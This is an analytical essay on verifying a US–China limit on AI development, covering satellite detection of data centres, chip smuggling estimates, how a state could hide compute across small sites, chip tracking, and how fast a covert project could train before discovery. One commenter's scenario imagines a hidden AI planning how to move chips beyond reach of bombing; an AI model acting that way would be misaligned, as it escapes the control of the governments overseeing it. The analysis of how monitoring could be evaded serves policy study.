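Utilities and local officials can learn about plans for a large electricity supply before construction starts. American developers need air-quality permits for diesel generators and gas turbines, and Epoch often finds addresses, blueprints and owners' names in the applications. But plans change, and many governments don't publish permits. A substation is also ambiguous evidence, since it may serve an unrelated facility next door. In China, substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings.

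Colossus, a large data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, shows how useful this equipment can be for checking a limit. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, local campaigners photographed 35 from the air. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from that October shows 12. The same kind of counting worked for missile silos, but the first pictures of Colossus's turbines came from an aircraft flown over the site to take them, and a foreign government could not do that over China.

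Cooling is harder to do without, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Cooling equipment can also indicate whether a finished building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for the coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in satellite images, and for water vapour above the cooling towers. At a site in Hebei province, Epoch's *Alibaba Zhangbei* noted snow in some of the fan openings in December 2025 and inferred that those chillers were off, since warm air would have melted the snow.

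Ordinary data centres also need cooling, but usually less. Epoch excluded one of Horinger's three zones because its cooling equipment looked too small for AI work. Observers could also miss an AI data centre, because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Heat-sensing satellites might help identify such buildings. One launched in March 2026 can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across, but the Federation leaves its use on data centres to future research.

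### Chip purchases and the supply chain

Chipmakers' accounts give outsiders a rough idea of how many chips exist. Epoch combines financial reports with analysts' estimates, and in January 2026 it estimated the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Sales figures reveal a buildup later than land clearing does. Epoch assumes that a chip enters use about three months after its sale, so owners may already be installing the chips when a quarter's accounts come out.

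Outsiders also know much less about who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) on chip ownership assigns all of Huawei's output to Chinese customers collectively. That gives a national total but doesn't show which company has the chips or which building they are in. Smuggled chips complicate even that total. A purchase of 50,000 chips looks the same whether the buyer wants to train a model or run a shopping website's recommendations.

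Chip factories are easier to watch because there are so few of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Observers can also use component shortages to estimate the most chips a country could be making. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

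A ceiling like this is available years ahead, earlier than any photograph of a building site, but it is likely to become less reliable. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, and foreign governments know less about those factories than about TSMC's.

### Spending and staff

Listed companies report their spending every quarter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. National totals this large are easy to see, but they don't identify individual projects, and they include computers that companies buy to serve ordinary customers.

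A smaller project might not stand out. Epoch's rule of thumb is $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion buys servers and networking. At the efficiency of the newest American sites, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost around $3 billion, which a large state could probably spread across a military or industrial budget.

Epoch's cost figures for Chinese sites are not independent evidence of the sites' size. Epoch calculates its $6.4 billion figure for Horinger by multiplying its own power estimate by the standard price per unit of power, so any error in the power estimate produces the same proportional error in the cost.

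Frontier AI development also takes many people. Rivals can notice a company hiring chip engineers or a well-known researcher changing jobs, sometimes before there is a building to photograph. But the same engineers also work on permitted products. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats the workforce mainly as a source of testimony. Three of its six main verification methods are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The size of the workforce doesn't help much unless someone inside the project talks or an agency gains access to its communications.

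### How Epoch estimates capacity

Epoch first estimates how much heat a site can remove. Its researchers identify the type of cooling unit in a high-resolution image, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the space each unit takes up. They then apply a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The next step is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

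where IT power is the power of the computing equipment alone. The overhead is there because lights and power supplies give off heat as well.

At one Google building in Omaha, for example, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW. Cooling capacity falls between a site's IT power, which is the power its computing equipment uses, and its total power, which Epoch assumes is 1.2 times IT power at Google sites. The building could therefore support about 175 to 210 MW of computing equipment.

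To convert power to compute, Epoch first estimates the number of chips by dividing the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. Companies sometimes disclose which chips they use, but more often Epoch has to infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time. It then multiplies the number of chips by their performance and converts the result to H100e.

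The power estimates are fairly good. Epoch thinks that 80 percent of the time they are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so an estimate of 100 MW usually means something between 71 and 140. Where it had another figure to compare, the cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of it. That range is a little flattering because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same comparison data. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists gives Epoch's range as roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300. (The Federation's study isn't fully independent, since its author had worked on Epoch's project.)

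Large errors tend to come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch calculated a power of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an absurd figure for its size, and later found that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Extra sources help catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

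Estimates of a site's compute are much less certain when nobody outside knows which chips it has. Epoch AI listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100e in a data set from June 2026. A page updated in July gives 32,000, on the assumption that Alibaba uses the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. A fourfold revision is a serious problem for anyone checking a national cap in H100e. The uncertainty will probably be worst in China, where buyers have used both domestic and imported chips.

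### How much power a given number of chips needs

Colossus had about 200,000 chips by early 2025, and its published capacity is about 300 MW. That works out at

300 MW ÷ 200,000 = 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip.

At the same rate, 100,000 chips would need about 150 MW and 500,000 chips about 750 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a gigawatt (1,000 MW) is enough for around a million American homes, so a site with 100,000 such chips would use as much electricity as a medium-sized city.

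Newer chips do more work per watt, so they need less power per H100e. The table uses Epoch's estimates, including those in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. The last column multiplies IT power by 1.3, the typical ratio of total site power to IT power, for comparison with the Colossus figure.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | IT power per H100e (kW) | Total power for 100,000 H100e (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
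| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 5.3 | 690 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 | 270 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 1.2 | 150 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 | 110 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 0.44 | 57 |

The two Chinese sites have almost identical power, but Epoch estimates that Horinger has two and a half times as much compute as the other. Both need far more electricity per H100e than the American sites, which makes Chinese computing easier to see from above as long as China relies on weaker chips.

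Compute is becoming easier to conceal. Epoch says the largest sites tend to attract reports, but many smaller ones, below 100 MW, could add up to a lot of compute. At the Colossus rate, a 100 MW site holds about 67,000 chips. With the technology Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, it would hold about 176,000 H100e. A fixed megawatt threshold therefore allows more compute each year, and negotiators would have to keep lowering it.

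The figures also cast some doubt on the MIRI team's judgment that satellites would be "very useful" for finding clusters of 10,000 H100e. At 1.5 kW per H100e, such a cluster needs about 15 MW. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite imagery best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can fit into existing commercial buildings and may lack the distinctive equipment. The sharper pictures from spy satellites don't help much if the building looks like its neighbours.

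### How much of the world Epoch has found

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 Epoch thought its map covered 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 it estimated 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how many chips are in use. Coverage tripled in about a year as Epoch expanded its search, so the remaining gap is due more to the limited effort of a small organisation than to limits on what is possible. Even so, about half of the world's AI compute was missing from the best public map, although most owners had made no special attempt to hide it.

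Coverage of China is much thinner. In September 2026 the map had 86 sites, three of them in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch's data. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China by mid-2024. Many of these may be small, and some may never open, so the share of Chinese compute that Epoch has missed may be lower than the 98 or 99 percent implied by the site counts. But Epoch's accuracy at Horinger or Zhangbei is weak evidence about its coverage of the sites it hasn't examined.

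Images also go out of date. Epoch AI had only two high-resolution images of Zhangbei, the later one from December 2025. Even in Memphis, one of the most closely watched places in the industry, Epoch listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 27 November 2026 and at 1,246 MW three days later. Nobody installs 300 MW of computers in three days, so the earlier figure had probably been out of date for a while.

### Data centres and missile silos

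In 1972 American satellites had to count silos. Large data centres are better targets in some respects and worse in others.

| | Soviet missile silos, 1972 | Large AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A shaft; a shelter of about 250 square metres could cover an American one | 100,000 square metres at Ajman, for 100 MW |
| Build time | Many months | Just over one year to about 3.6 years |
| Number | Most of 1,618 ICBM launchers | More than 250 AI sites built or announced in China by mid-2024 |
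| Ordinary civilian use | Almost none | Most of what they do |

The build times that GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) takes from Epoch are long enough for monitors to photograph a new campus many times. An observer who saw Horinger only once every six months would still have seen it three times before the first building opened. The size of a new campus also helps monitors.

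Analysts have fewer AI sites to watch than they had missile silos, but each site can matter far more. One silo was about 0.06 percent of the Soviet ICBM force, while Colossus 2 has computing power equivalent to nearly a tenth of the world's AI compute in January 2026. Failing to detect a site that large would be serious, but the largest sites are also the easiest to detect.

The biggest disadvantage for outside observers is that data centres also have civilian uses. China already had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023 (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*), and most had nothing to do with frontier AI. Analysts would have to pick out a forbidden site among hundreds of lawful ones that were also growing, and they lack the long photographic record that their predecessors had of Soviet missile fields. Declarations of large sites would make this easier.

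### Knowing what runs inside

Optical satellites can't photograph what is under a roof, but construction images sometimes show where the rows of equipment will go. Moving fans suggest that the equipment is on, and cars in the car park show mainly that people are at work. None of this indicates what the chips are calculating. The Federation of American Scientists finds imagery more useful for following construction than operations, because a finished site changes little.

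Outside observers may not even know which company is using a data center, because AI companies rent much of their compute, often under secret contracts. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of the Omaha site, even though Google owns it. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, still owns the original Colossus, but Epoch now lists Anthropic as its user, a change that satellite images of the building would not have shown.

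Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones. They classify satellite images as a supplement, less robust than their six main methods. That probably undervalues the images for verifying a limit on large sites, since a photograph can show that a building exists and roughly how much power it can use. The classification seems right for a limit on training runs or automated research, because the same rooftop fans run whether the chips are serving customers or doing a forbidden training run. Telling the two apart would require some check on how the chips were being used.

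## How much computing power could be hidden

A state could break a limit on AI by leaving some of its chips out of its declaration and running them at undeclared sites. Nobody has measured how many chips a government could hide this way. The closest evidence is the smuggling of restricted American chips into China, which has been growing.

### Chips smuggled into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

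The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as having left legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of this. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers (about 141,000 H100e) to a front company that passed them on to China. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has about 111,000 H100e less in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

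The researchers reduced these figures to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. They had little evidence about what share of smuggling is detected. They chose a median of about 25 percent, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent.

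The estimated total depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. If, hypothetically, 150,000 H100e of the alleged chips reached China, the total would be about 190,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found more than 70 distributors in one 2024 investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. For 2024, the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

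The export-side estimate had a median of 530,000 H100e, and the market-side estimate had a median of 700,000. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because the ranges (180,000 to 1.6 million and 230,000 to 2.3 million) are so wide that they were very likely to overlap. Averaging the two simulations narrowed the final range, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

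Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI took much of its market model from the CNAS work, which was also the starting point for analyst Aqib Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 H100e.

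Customs records provide another check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This method doesn't require guessing a detection rate, but it depends on both countries keeping honest records, and a government hiding chips could falsify its own.

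### What the smuggling record says about a deal

Private traders appear to have moved hundreds of thousands of chips past American export controls, and investigators learned of many of them afterwards. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. Most of the chips could therefore arrive even if the detection rate were high.

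Small purchases are particularly hard to track. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, often in large orders that included many other products. This is a tiny fraction of the estimated total, so public contracts evidently reveal little of the trade.

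But export controls are a poor model of an agreement. China has no duty to tell the United States what chips it owns, and selling restricted chips is not illegal there. Under an agreement that required declarations, China would have to list its chips, including the smuggled ones. Companies that now use smuggled chips in ordinary business would have a reason to declare them, since they could then keep using them openly.

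The people hiding chips under a deal would also differ from smugglers. Smugglers need customers, so they advertise, and reporters can contact them. A state hiding chips for its own project wouldn't advertise, and it could control the customs service, the power company and the police. So the detection rate under a deal could be higher or lower than 25 percent, and we can't tell which from the smuggling data.

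The data are more useful for showing how little outsiders know about China's starting stock. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding the range for smuggling gives a total between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China had signed a deal then and declared 1.9 million, outsiders couldn't have told from this evidence whether the declaration was complete or left out 900,000.

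Chips outside China complicate the count further. The smuggling estimate excludes foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) describes a gap in the controls that may have let Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries buy restricted chips. Nobody knows how many, if any, they bought, though orders from Southeast Asia have surged. An agreement would have to specify which country must declare these chips.

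ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends a "Know Your Customer" scheme (requiring sellers to identify the real buyer) or something similar. It argues that without better information on China's compute, Washington can't know how its controls are being circumvented. It also expresses hope that the US government already has a credible secret estimate. If so, the people who would verify a deal know more about China's compute than outsiders do.

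### The covert project in Plan A

Plan A, the proposed US–China deal to delay superintelligence, has a supplement on covert projects that estimates how much computing power China could hide under the agreement. The supplement considers a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal starts. It assumes that China does this competently and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

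The median estimate of hidden computing power is 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a range of 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 0.75 percent of the roughly 200 million H100e that the world has at the start of 2029 in the scenario. In the branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has only about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* describes the project's imagined site as hidden under a hydroelectric dam.

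The planners say the 1.5 million figure doesn't yet account for detection. This is confusing, because the range already excludes diversions that would give the United States unambiguous evidence. They presumably mean that someone could still discover the project after China had hidden the chips. They think a project of the scenario's size would very likely be found even without new verification technology, but they are more confident that lie detectors and better monitoring would rule one out by 2040.

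The assumption about American competence matters a lot, because smugglers had already brought about 3 percent of the world's AI compute into China by the end of 2025, on the median estimate. That is more than twice the top of the planners' range. The two percentages measure different things, since the United States had clear evidence of some of that smuggling and China might declare most of the chips. Still, the planners need enforcement to improve a lot before the deal begins. FDD complains that the Commerce Department's 2026 guidance added no new enforcement mechanisms and let firms keep using chips they had bought without a licence.

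Algorism, in an essay drafted with AI systems, makes a different criticism, which is that officials who have to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip records is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project may prefer the comfortable answer. The scale of the scenario makes this a serious problem. If inspectors were tracking 200 million H100e, an unexplained gap of 0.5 percent would be 1 million H100e, twice what the scenario's covert project has. Companies lose, scrap and miscount equipment all the time, so a gap of that size might not look suspicious.

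In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter argued that the planners worry too much, because governments frightened enough to sign such a deal probably wouldn't want to cheat, and no one else could run a project on 100,000 hidden chips. The commenter preferred a stricter deal than Plan A, which would also destroy chip factories and many existing chips. Under that deal, the commenter thought espionage would have an over 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project, and expected the other side to bomb it. The commenter thought Plan A was more vulnerable because a hidden project that built a smarter AI could use it to plan how to move some of the plentiful declared chips out of easy reach of bombing. Another participant replied that two governments that think AI is very dangerous will agree on a lower limit, but each will still be tempted to go slightly beyond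 it to gain an advantage.

The planners don't claim much precision. They say that many on their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis significantly. Their more basic argument is that a hidden project would be much smaller than the open ones. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e would go to AI research, so a hidden project with 500,000 would have roughly 0.5% as much compute as the open projects.

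### Many small sites

A state could spread its hidden chips across many sites. At the power use per H100e of xAI's first Colossus, 500,000 H100e would need 750 megawatts in total, or 7.5 megawatts at each of 100 sites. That is far below the 50 to 100 megawatts per site suited to satellite monitoring.

Spreading a training run across sites is hard because the chips have to communicate. Chips that train a model together each work on different data and have to combine their results, normally after every step, or their copies of the model drift apart. Very fast cables carry this traffic inside a data centre, but connections between cities are much slower.

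For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, a full set of updates takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips are idle about 94 percent of the time. If each site instead works alone for 100 steps before exchanging updates, the idle time falls to about 14 percent.

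Researchers have been trying to reduce this traffic without making the model worse. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, a newsletter on AI research, reported a DeepMind method that made training across distant sites about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. He concluded that developers would have less need for single vast data centres.

Dispersal still makes a training run less efficient. The longer sites train without synchronising, the more their copies of the model diverge, so the run may need extra computation to produce an equally good model. Every site also needs its own power, cooling, staff and network connections. A state might accept a large loss of efficiency to keep a project secret, but its hidden chips would probably achieve less than the same number of chips in a declared data centre.

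Spreading chips across more sites also creates more chances for someone to notice. If each site has an independent 2 percent chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that at least one is discovered rises from 2 percent with one site to about 87 percent with 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). This comparison somewhat overstates the added risk, because in practice a single large site would be easier to find than a small one. Finding one of the 100 sites would also expose only 1 percent of the chips, unless it led investigators to the rest. But if the deal required the parties to declare every site, even one undeclared building would prove a violation.

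### Following the chips

Dispersing chips does not change how many are missing from the records. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. They also expect secret data centres to be hard to detect, and note that chips are closer than buildings to the activity a deal would regulate. Finally, only a few companies make advanced chips, so monitors can start counting at the factory. Scher and Thiergart would still look for data centres, but expect tracking to be more reliable.

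Tracking gives verifiers a way to check whether a declaration is complete:

unexplained chips = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips retired − chips declared.

If a country made 1 million chips, imported 900,000, exported none, retired 200,000 and declared 1.6 million, it would have 100,000 to explain. Any of these figures can be wrong. For example, a country could report working chips as retired, so inspectors would want to see retired chips before anyone scrapped them.

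Scher and Thiergart describe two ways of keeping track of chips after they leave the factory. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately, but it requires physical access. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location. Each chip would answer messages from servers around the world, which would time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Delaying its reply could only make a chip appear farther away than it is.

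The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to sign its answers, because another computer could then answer in its place. It would also need new chips, or an extra processor beside each existing chip, with better protection against tampering than chips have now.

Neither method finds chips that were already missing when the tracking began. To find those, verifiers have to search sales and customs records like the ones used for the smuggling estimates. A threshold that exempts small sites would leave another gap. Scher and Thiergart note that clusters of 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, and conclude that monitors may need to watch even fairly small data centres.

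### How a hidden stock changes over time

Hidden chips wear out. The commenter who doubted the danger of covert projects had the impression that most chips break after about five years. He or she didn't measure this, but the estimate is good enough for a rough calculation. The table uses an assumed failure rate of a fifth of the working chips each year, and compares a project that gets no replacements with one that secretly adds 50,000 H100e at the end of every year.

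| Years after the deal starts | H100e left, no new chips | H100e left, 50,000 added a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 164,000 | 332,000 |
| 10 | 54,000 | 277,000 |

The project has about a tenth of its chips left after ten years if it gets no replacements, but with replacements it always has at least 250,000. A deal meant to last for decades therefore depends much more on stopping secret additions than on finding every chip at the start.

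Old chips also fall behind newer ones before they break. IFP found that developers had kept using earlier generations of AI chips for about four years to train frontier models. This helps a deal like Plan A, where declared data centres keep adding newer chips. If the declared stock grew tenfold and the hidden stock stayed at 500,000 chips, the hidden share would fall from 0.25 percent to 0.025 percent. A strict halt on new chips would remove this effect, because the declared chips would be just as old.

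Secret additions would most likely come from China's own factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, will increase its capacity for advanced chips from 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, an estimate it calls conservative. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. Huawei is also building its own factories.

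However, a bare die needs high-bandwidth memory to become a working AI chip, and for now China's shortage of that memory limits how many chips it can finish. As the shortage eases, verifiers would increasingly need inspectors in the factories. If China could make 2 million H100e a year, hiding 2.5 percent of one year's output would supply the 50,000 in the table.

If governments wait until the start of 2029 to make a deal, the same percentage of hidden chips will also represent about nine times as much compute as at the end of 2025. The 3 percent figure for smuggling implies that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. The planners' range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent would have been 22,000 to 310,000 H100e then, compared with 200,000 to 2.8 million at the start of 2029.

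But they could use the time to reduce that percentage by tracking new chips before agreeing on any limit. Even if every chip from before 2026 were untracked and still working in 2029, those chips would make up only 11 percent of the scenario's total. Scher and Thiergart include tracking chips and their supply chain among the measures governments need to start developing early.

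## What a hidden AI project could achieve before it was found

A secret missile in 1972 did not help its owner build the next one, so a small violation stayed small. A lead in AI might grow, because AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors. A hidden project that got slightly ahead could use its lead to go faster, and a violation that looked minor at first might be decisive two years later. The comparison with missiles is weakest on this point. How much this difference matters depends on what a lead would let a state do and how far a hidden project could get before somebody found it.

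### Whether a lead would be decisive

The case for a decisive advantage depends on speed. Suppose one country's AI project is six months ahead of another's, and a project advances ten times as fast once AI systems do most of its research. The leader would make five years of ordinary progress before its rival's research sped up too. Technical leads have mattered before. In a paper on international security, OpenAI cites the steamships and quinine that extended the military reach of European states, though it adds that AI's effect on geopolitics is very uncertain. A country five years ahead might learn to track its rival's missile submarines or disable its command networks before the rival knew that either was possible.

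The political scientist James Fearon gives the best argument against this in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to each other, because a disarming strike would have to work the first time and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

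Fearon is probably right about invasion, but a state can lose a great deal without being invaded. His argument also doesn't cover MIRI's main fear, a superintelligence that its own builder can't control. Karl Mueller writes in the same collection that fear of a rival's disarming strike could prompt a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. A covert project might therefore cause a war even if it produced no usable advantage.

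### The race between training and detection

Consider a hidden training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of an AI race, describes a run of this size as a thousand times larger than GPT-4's, and it is 10,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If each H100e performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a project with 500,000 of them needs

10²⁸ ÷ (500,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

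or about 1.6 years. A project with 100,000 needs 7.9 years.

If monitors have a 30 percent chance of discovering a project in any year, the chance that they find it before a run of *T* years ends is 1 − 0.7^T. They would have a 43 percent chance of catching the larger project before it finished and a 94 percent chance of catching the smaller one. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the same result would take a third of the computation. The larger project would then finish in about six months, and the chance of catching it in that time would fall to 17 percent. The smaller project would take 2.6 years, and the chance of catching it would fall to 61 percent.

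The 30 percent is an assumption, and nobody has good evidence for any particular number. But the example shows that the outcome depends heavily on the length of the run. If the gain from cheating is nine times the penalty, deterrence requires a 90 percent chance of catching the larger project. To achieve that, monitors would need a 77 percent chance of discovery each year, or 99 percent after a threefold gain in efficiency.

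Monitors also have to find a project early enough for governments to respond. If governments need six months to confirm the evidence and act, the chance that monitors find the larger project at least six months before it finishes is 32 percent at the original efficiency. With algorithms three times as efficient, the chance is about 1 percent, because the whole run then takes little more than six months.

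Other complications favour the monitors. A developer needs chips for experiments as well as for the final run. If the larger project spent half its computing power on experiments, the run would take 3.2 years, and monitors would find the project before the run finished 68 percent of the time. If a fifth of the working chips failed each year, as in the earlier example, the smaller project would have no chips left before it could finish its run, unless it got replacements or better algorithms.

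### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress usually means the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, whether from better methods or better data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates and found that, including their error bars, they ranged from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. His best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50, though he says this guess could easily change.

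Many of the estimates are near the low end of his range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months, a roughly three- to fourfold gain per year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a 3.5-fold gain per year from the length of the tasks that models can complete, but its confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the halving time at two months. One reader commented on the post that 60 was an overestimate but that 3 was too low.

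The high and low figures partly measure different things. MIRI's figure measures how quickly someone can match an ability that already exists. A developer can do this with little computation by training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the original's abilities using 3 percent of the training computation. Such shortcuts could help a covert project copy a foreign model, but they would help much less in building something nobody had built before.

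To show how much the disagreement matters, the table gives the length of the 10²⁸ FLOP run after a year of progress at different rates, and the chance that monitors find the project first.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 500,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 years, 43% | 7.9 years, 94% |
| 3 times | 6 months, 17% | 2.6 years, 61% |
| 10 times | 58 days, 6% | 9.5 months, 25% |
| 50 times | 12 days, 1% | 58 days, 6% |

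A cheat could take advantage of this by waiting. If efficiency improved threefold every year, the smaller project could start after two years and finish within another 11 months. It would be done after 2.9 years instead of 7.9, and the chance of discovery over the whole period would fall from 94 to 64 percent.

But the project would need to obtain the better algorithms, and it might struggle to invent them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design was 6.3 times in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. The conclusion about large models is extrapolated from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Similarly, a literature review described in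 Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the biggest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate.

If so, a small project is bad at discovering the improvements that matter most, but it can still copy them. This is why Plan A calls for lawful progress to come mainly from more chips and for algorithmic research to be held back. One of its planners explains in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects.

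### Compute used after training

Training FLOP is only a partial measure of how capable a model is. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they use more computation on each question. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* cites a finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. It also notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. A covert project could do the same and avoid a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP.

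A hidden project might not need to train a new model. A government could keep a copy of a frontier model from before the deal, or steal one, and use it for research. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights to produce each word fragment, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹³ useful operations a second when running the model (a tenth of the training rate), it produces 200 fragments a second, enough for four copies of the model producing 50 fragments a second each. On these assumptions, 500,000 chips could run two million copies at once.

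Two million AI copies would do less than two million scientists, because many would duplicate each other's efforts and they would compete with experiments for chips. Writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, Phil Trammell argued that limits on dividing up research and recombining the results could hold back even fully automated projects. The copies would still add greatly to a secret project's staff, and a cap on training runs wouldn't restrict them.

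### How much AI speeds up AI research

For much of 2026, the evidence did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. IFP reported that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached this threshold.

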